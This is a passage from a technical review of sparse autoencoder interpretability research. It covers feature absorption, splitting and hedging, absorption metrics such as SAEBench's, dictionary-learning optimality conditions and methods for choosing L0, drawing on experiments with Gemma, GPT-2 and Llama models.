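A latent can miss some words because of feature splitting, which is harmless here. In one SAE on layer 0, latent 7112 fires on words that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 fires on words that start with a capital "L". Each latent has a clear meaning, and together they cover the words that start with the letter, with no odd exceptions.

Chanin and colleagues separate splitting from absorption with a k-sparse probe, a classifier that may use only k latents. For the letter L, F1 rose by about 0.08 when they allowed a second latent and by less than 0.01 for each one after that. They treat an additional latent as one of the letter's main latents if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. They then count absorption in four steps:

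1. Find the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all of the letter's main latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200 such words, take a random sample of 200.
2. Estimate the ablation effect of every latent on each of these words, using integrated gradients, a faster approximation to zeroing the latents one by one.
3. Take the latent whose removal hurts the correct letter most. Count the word as absorbed if this latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
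4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

The researchers chose these thresholds by inspecting examples and report that the exact values matter little. Any F1 threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 would detect splitting about as well, and any lead from 0.5 to 3.0 would detect a dominant latent. For layers 0 to 3, comparing the correct letter with the strongest competing letter, instead of with the average of the other letters, gave almost the same curve.

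The cosine threshold is very weak, since about one in nine random directions in 2,304 dimensions would pass it. Chanin and colleagues describe it as a quick way to skip latents that obviously don't qualify before running the slower ablations. In most of the cases they found, the cosine was between 0.05 and 0.15. The main safeguard against coincidence is the requirement that one latent have a much larger effect than all the others.

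Because the metric relies on ablation, it works only in the earlier layers of the model. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0. Around layer 18, attention copies the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. After that point, changing the activation at the word has almost no effect on the answer, so the metric would return a rate near zero whether or not absorption occurred. Chanin and colleagues therefore report rates only for layers 0 to 17, though they expect absorption to continue in the later layers.

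Even in the early layers, the metric probably misses many cases. It excludes a word if two or more latents share the parent's direction fairly evenly, because none of them then exceeds the others by a large enough margin. It also excludes every case of partial absorption, because a word doesn't count if a main latent fires at all. In the toy example with a δ of 0.78, more than three quarters of the parent's direction had moved to the child's latent, but this metric would have recorded no absorption. The researchers accepted these omissions because they wanted to establish that absorption happens, and a conservative count is enough for that.

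### SAEBench's revised score

For *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) needed an absorption measure that works at every layer. They also inspected SAEs by hand and found that, in some, most cases of absorption were partial or involved several absorbing latents. The original metric leaves out both kinds.

Their version replaces ablation with a projection onto the probe direction. A latent with value a and decoder direction d contributes a(d·p) along the probe direction p. For each word that the probe classifies correctly, M is the sum of these contributions over the letter's main latents. If M is smaller than the projection of the activation itself, the main latents don't account for all of the letter, and the remaining latents with positive contributions count as absorbing. With A as the sum of their contributions, the score for the word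 is

A / (A + M)

The score is 0 if the main latents account for everything. The SAE's overall score is the average over words. In the toy example, M is 0.22 and A is 0.78, so the score is 0.78, compared with 0 under the original metric. On "short", where the main latent is inactive, the score is 1.

The revised metric can set a minimum cosine between absorbing latents and the probe, a minimum share of the letter that they must account for, and a maximum number of them. All three thresholds are off by default. Any latent that happens to point slightly towards the probe can then count as absorbing, while latents that point slightly away are left out of A, so they don't offset the positive contributions.

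This could inflate the scores considerably. Suppose the main latent has a cosine of 0.6 with the probe, and 50 unrelated latents fire just as strongly in random directions. About 25 of them will have a small positive cosine with the probe, averaging 0.017, so together they contribute about 0.4. In this hypothetical case, the main latent falls a little short of the full projection about half the time by chance, and the word's score is then about 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4 even with no absorption. Real latents aren't random directions, so the size of the problem is uncertain, but a score well above zero doesn't prove absorption. The original metric is better for showing that a case is real, while SAEBench's is more useful for comparing SAEs, provided chance overlap affects them about equally.

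*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the spelling test to SAEs on GPT-2 and extends it to families of concepts. It reports both kinds of measure, a fractional score like SAEBench's and "full absorption", which requires the main latents to be inactive and a single other latent to account for at least 40% of the projection.

Nobody seems to have checked SAEBench's absorption score as thoroughly as its other tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's measures and advised against using two. He left out the absorption score because it is meant to diagnose one specific failure, not to measure overall quality.

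### Which SAEs absorb more

In the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found higher absorption rates in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, but no clear pattern by layer. The letters with the most absorption varied widely from one SAE to another, so an average over all 26 can hide a letter whose main latent is nearly useless.

Karvonen and colleagues found the same two trends with their own score. They trained SAEs of seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Absorption fell as L0 rose. Chance overlap can't easily explain the fall, because more active latents should produce more overlap and raise the score. Absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. It also increased with width in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, on both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

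Both trends would be expected if the sparsity objective causes absorption. A low L0 increases the benefit of activating one fewer latent. A wide SAE has room for more latents that track a single word, and each of these can absorb the word's first-letter feature. However, the trend with width may be confounded, because Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same 500 million tokens, which gave the wider ones less training data per latent.

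Absorption also depends on the design of the SAE. With 65,000 latents, standard ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had the worst absorption scores of the seven designs and Matryoshka SAEs the best, at least in the usual range of L0. Above an L0 of about 200, Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead on the benchmark's tests. Better reconstruction did not reliably go with less absorption. Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but reconstructed activations less accurately. Gated SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than p-annealing SAEs, which gradually change the form of the sparsity penalty during training, but consistently had more absorption. The SAEs were trained on identical activations, so these differences suggest that absorption is not a property of the activations alone.

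Absorption still requires the studied model to represent the parent feature, such as "starts with S". On Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, Karvonen and colleagues got substantially different patterns in absorption and in other tests that depend on known concepts. They suspect that small models represent features such as spelling too weakly for these tests to work. They did not apply the absorption test to a model with random weights, because such a model has never learned which words start with S. This task therefore can't use a random-weight model to separate the effects of the training method from those of the studied model, which is one of the standard ways to do so.

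Chanin and colleagues report absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all, across three models and three sparsity mechanisms. Nearly all were Gemma Scope SAEs, which used JumpReLU and were trained on Gemma 2 2B with either 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The reported rates cover only layers 0 to 17. Citing limited computing power, the researchers added only a few SAEs of their own, on the early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained L1 SAEs on both models but TopK SAEs only on Llama. The absorption rate was above zero in each SAE, but it could differ widely between them.

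All of these tests also used the same task, and first letters may be unusually prone to absorption. Every word that starts with S is a potential child of "starts with S", and a wide SAE has latents for many individual words. Karvonen and colleagues expect the same incentive for absorption wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal" and "red" implies "colour". The toy models support that expectation, but they can't show how often absorption occurs. For a latent that seems to track deception, for example, researchers have no equivalent of a spelling list for counting the cases it misses.

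## What the sparsity objective implies for hierarchical features

The δ argument covers only one family of SAEs. As Shi and colleagues point out, it therefore does not establish whether the best possible SAE absorbs features. Better training might avoid absorption if the objective only permits it, but will produce more of it if the lowest loss requires it.

In the simplest case, the lowest loss does require it. Suppose the data contain only a parent f₀ and a child f₁, represented by perpendicular unit vectors, and the SAE has no biases. Decoder columns have length 1, so by the triangle inequality the latent values on a token add up to at least the length of the reconstruction:

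Σ zᵢ ≥ ‖Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ = ‖x̂‖

No SAE can therefore reconstruct f₀ with a total below 1, or f₀ + f₁ with a total below √2. Full absorption reaches both minimums, with one latent along f₀, another along f₀ + f₁, and only one of them active at a time. Any SAE that reaches them must have every active latent pointing in the direction of the reconstruction. Allowing some reconstruction error makes the best latent values slightly smaller but doesn't change the latents' directions. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites a proof of the same conclusion for two nested features.

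This argument doesn't extend directly to many features that occur in many combinations, because the SAE would need a latent for each combination.

### Why an optimal latent never fires only alongside another

The conditions that Dorrell derives are for dictionary learning, the version of the problem without an encoder, in which each token simply gets its ideal latent values. In the notation used here, the loss is the average over tokens of

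‖Dz + c − x‖² + 2λ Σ zᵢ

with every zᵢ ≥ 0 and every column of D of length 1. At a local optimum, no small change to the latent values can lower this loss. Dorrell works out what that implies for the relationship between latents.

A parent and child show the main idea. Let one latent, with value z₀ and column d₀, fire whenever the parent is present, and let another, with z₁ and d₁, fire whenever the child is. Now make a small change of size ε:

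z₀ → z₀ − εz₁

d₁ → d₁ + εd₀

The reconstruction stays exactly the same, because the child's column now supplies what the parent's latent has stopped supplying. The parent's latent also stays non-negative if ε is small enough, since it is active wherever the child's latent is. If θ is the angle between the two columns, the child's column now has a length of about 1 + ε cos θ. Restoring it to length 1 raises z₁ by the same factor, so the sum of the latent values changes by about

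−εz₁ + εz₁ cos θ = −ε(1 − cos θ)z₁

This is negative unless the two columns are identical. A pair of latents that faithfully tracks a strict hierarchy is therefore never a local optimum, because a small step towards absorption lowers the objective. This argument assumes that latent values can be chosen freely, but unlike the δ argument, it doesn't need perpendicular directions, features of fixed strength or an absence of biases. A real encoder would have to subtract ε times the child's pre-ReLU value from the parent's. That value is often negative when the child is absent, so subtracting it would make the parent's latent fire too strongly.

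Dorrell's general condition covers all the latents at once. Let uⱼ be the value of latent j on a token divided by its average over all tokens, and let θᵢⱼ be the angle between columns i and j. For every latent i, an optimal dictionary (the set of decoder columns) must satisfy

(1 − cos θᵢ₁, …, 1 − cos θᵢₘ) ∈ convex hull of {(u₁, …, uₘ) on tokens where zᵢ = 0}

The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them. Across the tokens where latent i is inactive, some weighted average of the other latents' relative values must therefore match 1 − cos θ for every one of those latents at once. For a single pair, 1 − cos θᵢⱼ must lie between the lowest and highest values that uⱼ takes while latent i is inactive. If latent j is active only when latent i is, both of those values are 0, so the two columns must be the same. An optimal latent is therefore never active only when another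 is.

Features that vary independently pass easily because when one is inactive, the others can still take their full range of values. Mutually exclusive categories with perpendicular columns also pass if some tokens belong to none of them. Full absorption passes too because it turns the hierarchy into two such categories, for example "labrador" and "any other dog".

The problem remains when the dictionary leaves out the child feature. Dorrell uses a similar condition on the reconstruction error to show that if the dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent, the "dog" column must tilt towards the missing "labrador" direction, even when the two features are perpendicular.

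These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so they can rule out solutions but can't identify the best of those that remain. They are also less informative about hierarchies with exceptions, because a solution with a separate latent for each feature can satisfy them if the child sometimes appears without the parent. In the toy experiment of Chanin and colleagues, however, the SAE still absorbed part of the parent when the child appeared alone 5% of the time.

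### Splitting without a natural end

Wide SAEs can also avoid overlapping latents by dropping the parent's latent and keeping only more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found a well-known example with base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A small SAE had one latent for base64 text, while a larger one had separate latents for digits in base64, letters in base64, and base64 that encodes ASCII characters.

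Dorrell argues that we can't conclude from the larger SAE that the network has only several specific representations of base64 and no general one, because the objective would split the latent even if the network represented the whole hierarchy. If "base64" and "digit in base64" have perpendicular directions of equal strength, giving the combination its own latent cuts the penalty on tokens with both features from 2 to √2, or by about 29%.

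The same saving is possible whenever two latents with different columns fire on one token. With unlimited latents, an optimal dictionary therefore has at most one active latent per token. Tokens can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from the decoder bias c. When λ is close to zero, the best c is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. For larger λ, tokens within a distance λ of c need no latent. The smallest dictionary that reaches the global optimum has one latent for each ray needed to cover the remaining tokens.

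Splitting can therefore stop early if the data are simple enough. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional points arranged in a cross, only four latents became active, one for each arm. But the number of rays need not match the number of features. Activations in a language model vary in hundreds of dimensions, so almost every token presumably lies on its own ray. Gao and colleagues had warned that an SAE with a latent in every direction could reconstruct every activation without revealing anything about it. Dorrell's result implies that such an SAE is also optimal under an L1 penalty.

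No real SAE comes near this limit. The main training set of Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion activation vectors, so an SAE with one latent per vector would have more than 200 times as many latents as the 34-million-latent SAE mentioned earlier. The limit shows that the penalty favors splitting features further as SAEs get wider, but it doesn't predict how far a particular SAE will split them.

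The earlier two-cloud example, in which 1,000 random latents beat the best two, shows a similar preference in a finite dictionary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, centred the clouds on μ and −μ and added random noise of standard deviation 1 in every dimension. When μ has length 2, one can assign more than 95% of the points to the right cloud. The intended dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre, and an SAE with only two latents finds roughly this solution when the penalty weight is between 1 and 3.

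The dictionary of 1,000 latents involved almost no training. Makelov and colleagues drew the encoder rows at random from the data distribution, scaled the same vectors to length 1 for the decoder columns, and gave every latent the same bias. They tuned only the overall scale of the encoder to the penalty. The dictionary's advantage over the two-latent one held for every penalty weight up to about 7. Above that, the two-latent dictionary has no active latents on more than 98% of the points. Because the random dictionary isn't fitted to a particular sample, more data would not reverse the result. The SAEs they trained with many latents also used many of them.

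Much of this is due to the noise. A point has an average squared length of 104, of which 100 comes from the noise. A dictionary with only the directions μ and −μ can account for at most 5 of this, while a thousand random directions can recover some of the remaining 99. The example therefore shows an SAE using its spare latents to reconstruct noise more than it shows one clean feature breaking up.

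Makelov and colleagues also observed excessive splitting in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Which name comes first is a binary property, yet the SAE spread it over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents play different causal roles in the model, so for now the split is weak evidence of finer structure in the network.

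Sometimes the network's own geometry contributes to splitting. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that splitting is unavoidable if a feature has more dimensions than the number of latents allowed to fire for it and the reconstruction error has to be low. For example, suppose a feature's values form a circle in a plane, as the days of the week may do, and only one latent can fire at a time. With n evenly spaced latents, the worst squared error is sin²(π/n) of the squared length, which is about 15% for 8 latents and 4% for 16. Because only one latent can fire at a time, getting the error below 1% takes 32 latents.

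### When one parent latent replaces its children

In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for a different effect, in which a single parent latent replaces all the children's latents and the SAE loses the differences between the children. They derive a threshold above which this replacement gives a lower training loss than keeping the children's latents.

Their data have a parent direction v and K children with directions

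uᵢ = v + αrᵢ

where v and all the rᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors and α sets how much the children differ. If k children are active on a token, the activation is their sum, which is kv plus α times each of the k active rᵢ. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for every active latent, whatever its value. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of encoding such a token:

- With one latent per child, the reconstruction is exact and the cost is λk.
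- With a single latent along v, the reconstruction is kv. The error is α²k and the penalty is λ, so the cost is α²k + λ.

The parent latent is at least as cheap when λ(k − 1) ≥ α²k, which gives the threshold

λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

With three active children and α = 0.5, the parent latent gives a lower loss than the children's latents when λ is above 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. At λ = 0.5, for example, the loss is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 with the parent latent and 1.5 with the children's latents. At λ = 0.3, these become 1.05 and 0.9, so the children's latents give the lower loss. The threshold falls from 2α² for two active children towards α² as the number of active children grows. With only one active child, the parent latent never gives the lower loss.

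The formula compares only these two strategies. Zhang and colleagues also consider dictionaries that combine a parent latent with latents for some of the differences rᵢ, and show that such a mixture never has a lower loss than both pure strategies. However, a wide SAE can also have a latent that points along the sum of the three active children. This latent reconstructs the token exactly on its own, with a loss of only 0.5 when λ = 0.5. With K children there are 2ᴷ − 1 such combinations, so this works only if K is small or the SAE is very wide. The threshold therefore applies to SAEs that are too narrow to give each common combination its own latent.

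When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on artificial data of this kind, the switch came within one active latent of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a language model is weaker. For public SAEs on Pythia-160M, they preregistered the prediction that families of words with a higher estimated threshold would less often share a single top latent, with a rank correlation of −0.6 or below. The correlation was +0.41. They traced much of the discrepancy to the sizes of the families and developed a different measure, based on how closely decoder columns match the parent and child directions. On new families, this measure gave correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. These results are more credible because they fixed the measure before testing the new families, but they developed it after the original test had failed. The correlations also test only the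 order of the families, not the location of the threshold.

### Whether training reaches these optima

An optimum describes a trained SAE only if training gets close to it. Plascencia tested whether training does so, using artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. In some pairs, one feature could appear only with the other. Each SAE had 256 or 512 latents and an L1 penalty. A latent counted as merged if its column was close to a mixture of two features and clearly different from either alone, as the child's column is under full absorption.

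Across 200 training runs, no SAE recovered all the features and none contained a merged latent. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their latents fired 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. For a typical feature, the best-matching latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the feature. Doubling the training time in one setting raised that figure from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure also produced no full recoveries and no merged latents.

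So a proof about the global optimum doesn't guarantee what training will produce. But we can learn little about absorption from this experiment, because the SAEs failed just as badly when none of the pairs were nested, and absorption can't occur in an SAE that finds neither the parent nor the child. The setting was also hard, with about eight overlapping features active at a time, and the penalties were weak. The strongest would reduce a lone feature's value by about 0.01, when the features had strengths between 1 and 2. When Chanin and colleagues used four perpendicular features, training did go most or all of the way to absorption.

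In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) attribute absorption to training that gets stuck. They study a loss with no sparsity penalty, in which only the activation function keeps latents inactive, and assume that features are extremely rare. Under these conditions, a dictionary of the true features has a loss close to zero, but other dictionaries can reach an equally low loss without containing any true feature. Absorption patterns appear at partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the loss. Better optimisation could in principle escape these minima.

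The two losses reward different things, so this only seems to contradict the results for the L1 penalty. To make the analysis tractable, Tang and colleagues approximate their loss by weighting each feature by how often it appears alone. A strict child never appears without its parent, so if the two are separate features, the child has a weight of zero and drops out of the approximate loss. The approximation therefore removes exactly the tokens on which absorption lowers an L1 penalty. The analysis may explain why some SAEs group related concepts poorly, but it can't show that a penalised objective would recover a parent and a child separately.

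Dorrell checked whether real SAEs meet the conditions for an optimum, using a public L1 SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On about 65,000 tokens from the same source, Dorrell tested every pair among the roughly 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of the tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Adding rarer latents raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and there were still no violations.

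Violations did appear when Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from other layers:

| Layer | Violating pairs | Share of variance not reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 146 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 22 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.38 |

Changing the text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, while French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it fires so widely that some latents for ordinary grammar never fire without it. On OpenWebText, these grammar latents almost always fire without it, in one case 2,115 times out of 2,129. The apparent hierarchy comes from using the SAE on unfamiliar text, so Dorrell suggests using the test, which takes little compute, to detect when a dictionary no longer fits the data.

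The violations show that an SAE can fail the test, but the test is easy to pass. If a latent fires on 1% of tokens, its typical active value is 100 times its average over all tokens, while 1 − cos θ is never more than 2. As Dorrell notes, a single token on which the child's latent fires and the parent's doesn't can be enough to pass. The partially absorbed toy SAE of Chanin and colleagues would pass because its parent latent switched off on roughly 1.4% of the points with both features. The clean result on OpenWebText therefore rules out strictly nested pairs among the latents tested, but it can't show how much absorption produced that result or how close the SAE is to an optimum.

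## Latents that merge correlated features

Absorption depends on a sparsity objective, but an SAE can also mix features without one. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that correlation between features is enough to cause this when an SAE has too few latents to separate them. The paper traced this effect, which it called feature hedging, to the reconstruction error. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found similar merging in SAEs that have enough latents but can activate too few of them at a time.

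### One latent for two features

Suppose an SAE has a single latent, no biases and no sparsity penalty. Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular unit vectors. An activation equals f₁ with probability 0.20, f₁ + f₂ with probability 0.05, and zero otherwise. Since f₂ appears only when f₁ does, f₁ is the parent feature and f₂ is the child.

If the decoder column d has length 1, the best value for the latent on an activation x is d·x, which leaves a squared error of ‖x‖² − (d·x)². Writing d = af₁ + bf₂ with a² + b² = 1, the average error is

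0.30 − [0.20a² + 0.05(a + b)²]

A latent that tracks f₁ exactly has a = 1 and b = 0, so its error is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.050. To find the best latent, we maximise the bracket. Its maximum is the larger eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (0.25, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05), which is (3 + √5)/20, or about 0.262. The corresponding direction is

f₁ + (√5 − 2)f₂ ≈ f₁ + 0.24f₂

and the error falls to about 0.038.

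The exact latent has no error when f₁ is alone and an error of 1 when both features are present. The merged latent has an error of about 0.05 when f₁ is alone and about 0.55 when both are present. Tokens with f₁ alone are four times as common as tokens with both, but the merged latent still gives a lower total error, because it adds only about 0.05 on each token with f₁ alone and removes about 0.45 on each token with both.

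The encoder row must also equal d within the plane of the two features for the latent to take the value d·x on both f₁ and f₁ + f₂. The merged direction is the only optimum, so every training run that reaches the minimum learns it. Recurrence across seeds therefore can't distinguish this latent from one that tracks a real feature.

### Synthetic tests of hedging

Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on data with the same probabilities, using random perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The latent's cosine similarity with f₂ was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with f₁, in both the encoder and the decoder. Their SAEs had biases, which raise the theoretical ratio from 0.24 to 0.25.

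They also calculated the loss for every mixture of a parent and a child at two other sets of probabilities, with an L1 coefficient of either 0 or 0.1. The minimum was always at a mixture, and it was the same mixture with both coefficients. By the calculation above, the best direction is about f₁ + 0.30f₂ when the parent is alone on 30% of tokens and with the child on 10%, and about f₁ + 0.85f₂ when these percentages are swapped. A stronger penalty doesn't prevent the mixing because the child never appears without the parent, so adding some of the child's direction to the parent's latent doesn't make the latent fire more often.

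Other relationships between the features gave different results:

- When f₁ and f₂ were independent, the latent learned f₁ correctly. The decoder bias, however, picked up f₂ with a size of 0.2, which was the probability of f₂. A bias is in effect a latent that is always on, so every feature is its child.
- When f₂ was present on 20% of tokens with f₁ and 10% of tokens without it, the latent included some of f₂ at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. Leaning towards f₂ now makes the latent fire on tokens that contain only f₂, and a strong penalty discourages this.
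- When those two percentages were swapped, the latent included a negative amount of f₂. A stronger penalty did not prevent this, since a negative encoder weight never makes a latent fire more often.

With two latents, the SAE recovered both features perfectly in the two correlated cases, even at the low penalty. The shortage of latents is therefore necessary for the merging in these experiments. For a strict hierarchy, adding the second latent replaces hedging with absorption, which changes the parent's latent differently:

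| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Latents available | One for two features | One for each feature |
| Encoder row of parent's latent | f₁ + 0.24f₂ | f₁ − δf₂ |
| Decoder column of parent's latent | f₁ + 0.24f₂ | f₁ |
| Relationship needed | Any correlation | A hierarchy, or nearly one |
| Source of the incentive | Reconstruction error | Sparsity objective |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Less hedging | More absorption |

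The last row of the table suggests that narrowing an SAE to reduce absorption increases hedging. The same trade-off occurs within a single dictionary in SAEs with nested groups of latents.

The symmetry between encoder and decoder also makes hedging hard to detect from a finished SAE. Zhang and colleagues used a "hedge score" of 1 − |cos|, where cos is the cosine between a latent's encoder row and its decoder column. The median score for the main latents of 50 word families in Pythia-160M was 0.014, and they concluded that hedging did not explain the failure of their preregistered prediction. But the merged latent in the example above has identical encoder and decoder directions, so its hedge score is 0. Full absorption, with an encoder row of f₁ − f₂ and a decoder column of f₁, gives a score of 0.29. Because the score rises with absorption rather than hedging, a low value is not evidence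 against hedging.

### Hedging in language models

To look for hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues added latents to SAEs partway through training. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, giving that feature a latent should remove that part from the old one. They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on the same further 250 million tokens. For each original latent, they took the difference between its decoder columns in the two versions. They measured how much of this difference lay in the span of the 64 new columns and subtracted the amount that lay in the span of 64 random directions. The "hedging degree" is the average of this result over the original latents.

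Hedging degree is measured on decoder columns because absorption should leave the parent's column unchanged. Most of the SAEs were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Hedging degree was far higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, and fell as width grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero. A very low L0 raised it somewhat in BatchTopK SAEs, but width mattered much more, and layer made little difference. BatchTopK SAEs had higher hedging degrees than L1 SAEs, perhaps because an L1 penalty discourages merging between positively correlated features, as it did in the synthetic data.

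The random baseline may be too lenient. Trained columns tend to point in the directions where activations vary most, and any unrelated drift between the two versions probably lies in those directions too, so a small positive score could arise without hedging. The result at 65,536 latents is therefore weak evidence of hedging. The steep rise in narrow SAEs is harder to explain by drift.

Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent came to respond to stylesheet links in web page code. Of the old latents, the one whose component along the new latent's direction shrank the most responds to "rel", an attribute used in such links. This is consistent with the parent feature's latent having included part of a child feature that had no latent of its own, but it is only one pair, chosen because it showed the largest change.

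Chanin and colleagues expect hedging in nearly every SAE trained on a language model, because even SAEs with tens of millions of latents appear to miss features, and few features of language are independent. They tested SAEs with at most 65,536 latents, on models with about 2 billion parameters or fewer, so the extent of hedging in larger SAEs or models is unknown.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can also have too few active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so an input had two features on average. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly.

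They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. Training still moved away from it, so an unlucky start can't explain the result. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0 but none of each other's features. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the same latents gained a negative component of feature 0.

The cause resembles that of hedging. With a budget of 1.8, the latent for feature 0 must be inactive on some inputs that contain the feature. If feature 1 is active on such an input and the two features often occur together, adding a little of feature 0 to the column for feature 1 reduces the average error. If they rarely occur together, subtracting a little can help, because the decoder bias may already add an average amount of feature 0 on every input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French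 poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" only because the two topics rarely occur together. The tight budget causes merging here, where the features are only correlated, but an earlier experiment showed that it causes absorption when one feature implies another.

A larger test used 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 features present at a time. The SAE recovered every feature at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18, it mixed some features but still learned many correctly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was at least partly wrong, and the latents for common features were affected most.

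Mistakes caused by a low L0 can remain after L0 is raised. In one run, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an L0 of 2, raised it steadily to 11 over the first 25,000 training steps, and kept it there for the last 5,000. Many latents were still wrong at the end. When they instead started at 20 and lowered L0 to 11, the SAE learned the correct features.

### Why a reconstruction plot does not reveal the problem

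Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting the share of variance they explain against L0, and they count an SAE as better if it explains more at the same L0. This comparison favors merging because merging improves reconstruction. In the one-latent example, the correct latent and the merged latent fire on the same 25% of tokens, so both have an L0 of 0.25. The correct latent accounts for 83% of the average squared length of the activations and the merged one for 87%, so the merged latent looks better.

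Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found much larger differences in reconstruction quality on the data with 50 features. They built an SAE from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 inputs was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE that had learned incorrect latents at the same L0. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the SAE built from the true directions, even though their latents barely resembled the features.

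A training method that found the true features would therefore score worse in this comparison at any L0 below the true L0. The plot is less misleading when L0 is high enough for the correct dictionary to use all the latents it needs. But in a language model, nobody knows this L0 in advance, and a smooth curve doesn't show it.

### Looking for the right L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a test that uses only the decoder and some activations. If each column represents one feature, most columns should be nearly perpendicular to any given activation, because most features are absent from it. Columns that mix many features will overlap with far more activations. The researchers calculate

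dᵢ·(x − c)

for every latent i and every activation x in a batch of b, where c is the decoder bias. They sort all the results from highest to lowest and take the one at position n × b. This number is the "nth decoder projection score". The rank n should be well above any plausible L0, so that the score describes latents that ought to be silent, and at most about half the number of latents. A lower score suggests less mixing.

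They trained SAEs on the data with 50 features, with an L0 from 2 to 25 and five seeds for each value. The score was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for n = 12 and n = 18, and was nearly flat for L0 values just above 11. A simpler measure, the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder columns, was also lowest at 11.

For language models, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared the score with how well k-sparse probes performed on more than 100 classification tasks. In both models, the score rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near that point. The score had a clear minimum on Llama. On Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0, so the point where it began to rise sharply was more informative than its minimum.

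On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the score for BatchTopK SAEs was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250 for every n that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried. JumpReLU SAEs had a clear minimum there only for n = 16,000, and they did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at probing when L0 was high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is because JumpReLU latents have separate thresholds. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, and they concluded that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. That is a broad conclusion to draw from three layers of two small models, although the score rose at low L0 in every case.

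The test requires training a separate SAE for each L0. The researchers also tried adjusting L0 automatically during a single run. Their procedure starts with a high L0 and moves down, since too low a value can do lasting damage. It estimates how each change affects the score. The procedure worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, where the score is noisy and responds slowly to changes in L0.

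### Whether one L0 is correct

The spelling task points to lower values, since the best L0 for individual latents there was at most about 100. The two tests treat weak activations differently. Spelling F1 counts a latent as active whenever it fires, so every unwanted activation lowers precision, whereas a probe can learn to ignore weak ones.

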